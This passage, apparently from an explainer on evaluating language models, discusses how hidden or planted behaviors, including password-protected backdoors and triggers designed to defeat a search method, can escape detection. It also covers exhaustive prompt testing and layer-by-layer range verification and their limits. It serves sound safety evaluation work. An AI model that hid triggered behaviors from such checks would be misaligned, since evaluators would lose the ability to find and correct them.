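More computing power won't always help, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can plant behaviors that no feasible search will find, such as the password-protected one described earlier. Wu and Hilton give a related example, a model that outputs a 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers and each has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A failed search may therefore be very weak evidence about how probable an output is.

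An evaluator can make a failed search more informative by measuring how often the method finds behaviors that were planted deliberately. If a colleague hides 100 behaviors in copies of the model and the search finds 95, a failure on the real model is decent evidence that it has no behaviors of that kind, but poor evidence against a trigger that someone designed to defeat the method.

If a problem is small enough, we can prove that no eliciting prompts have been missed. The simplest way is to test every prompt, as Baker and colleagues did with all 64 prompts of six symbols. Wu and Hilton's transformers have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives 2.3 billion two-token prompts, fewer than Wu and Hilton ran for each distribution. It would therefore be feasible to test them all under greedy decoding and find exactly which ones cause a behavior. Testing every three-token prompt would take about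 26,000 times as many runs as Wu and Hilton made for one distribution.

Another kind of proof works through the network layer by layer, without listing the prompts, and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value that each number in the network can take on the allowed inputs. If the target token's logit range lies entirely below another token's, none of those inputs can make the target the top choice. A verifier can also divide the inputs into small regions and check each one to find a region that lies entirely within the solution set and a larger region that contains all of it.

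The ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the network calculates x − x, the true result is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess can grow with every layer. Dividing the inputs into smaller regions reduces the excess, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A ten-token prompt in one of Wu and Hilton's small transformers enters the network as 5,120 numbers, and cutting each number's range in half would create about 10¹⁵⁴¹ regions. Practical verifiers divide the inputs more selectively, but for a model the size of a commercial chatbot the ranges will usually still be too wide to prove anything useful.

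A developer can sometimes shrink the set of prompts instead. If the bank let customers choose from 500 fixed questions, cleared the conversation after each one and always gave each question the same answer, it could prove that none of them produces the harmful response by running all 500.
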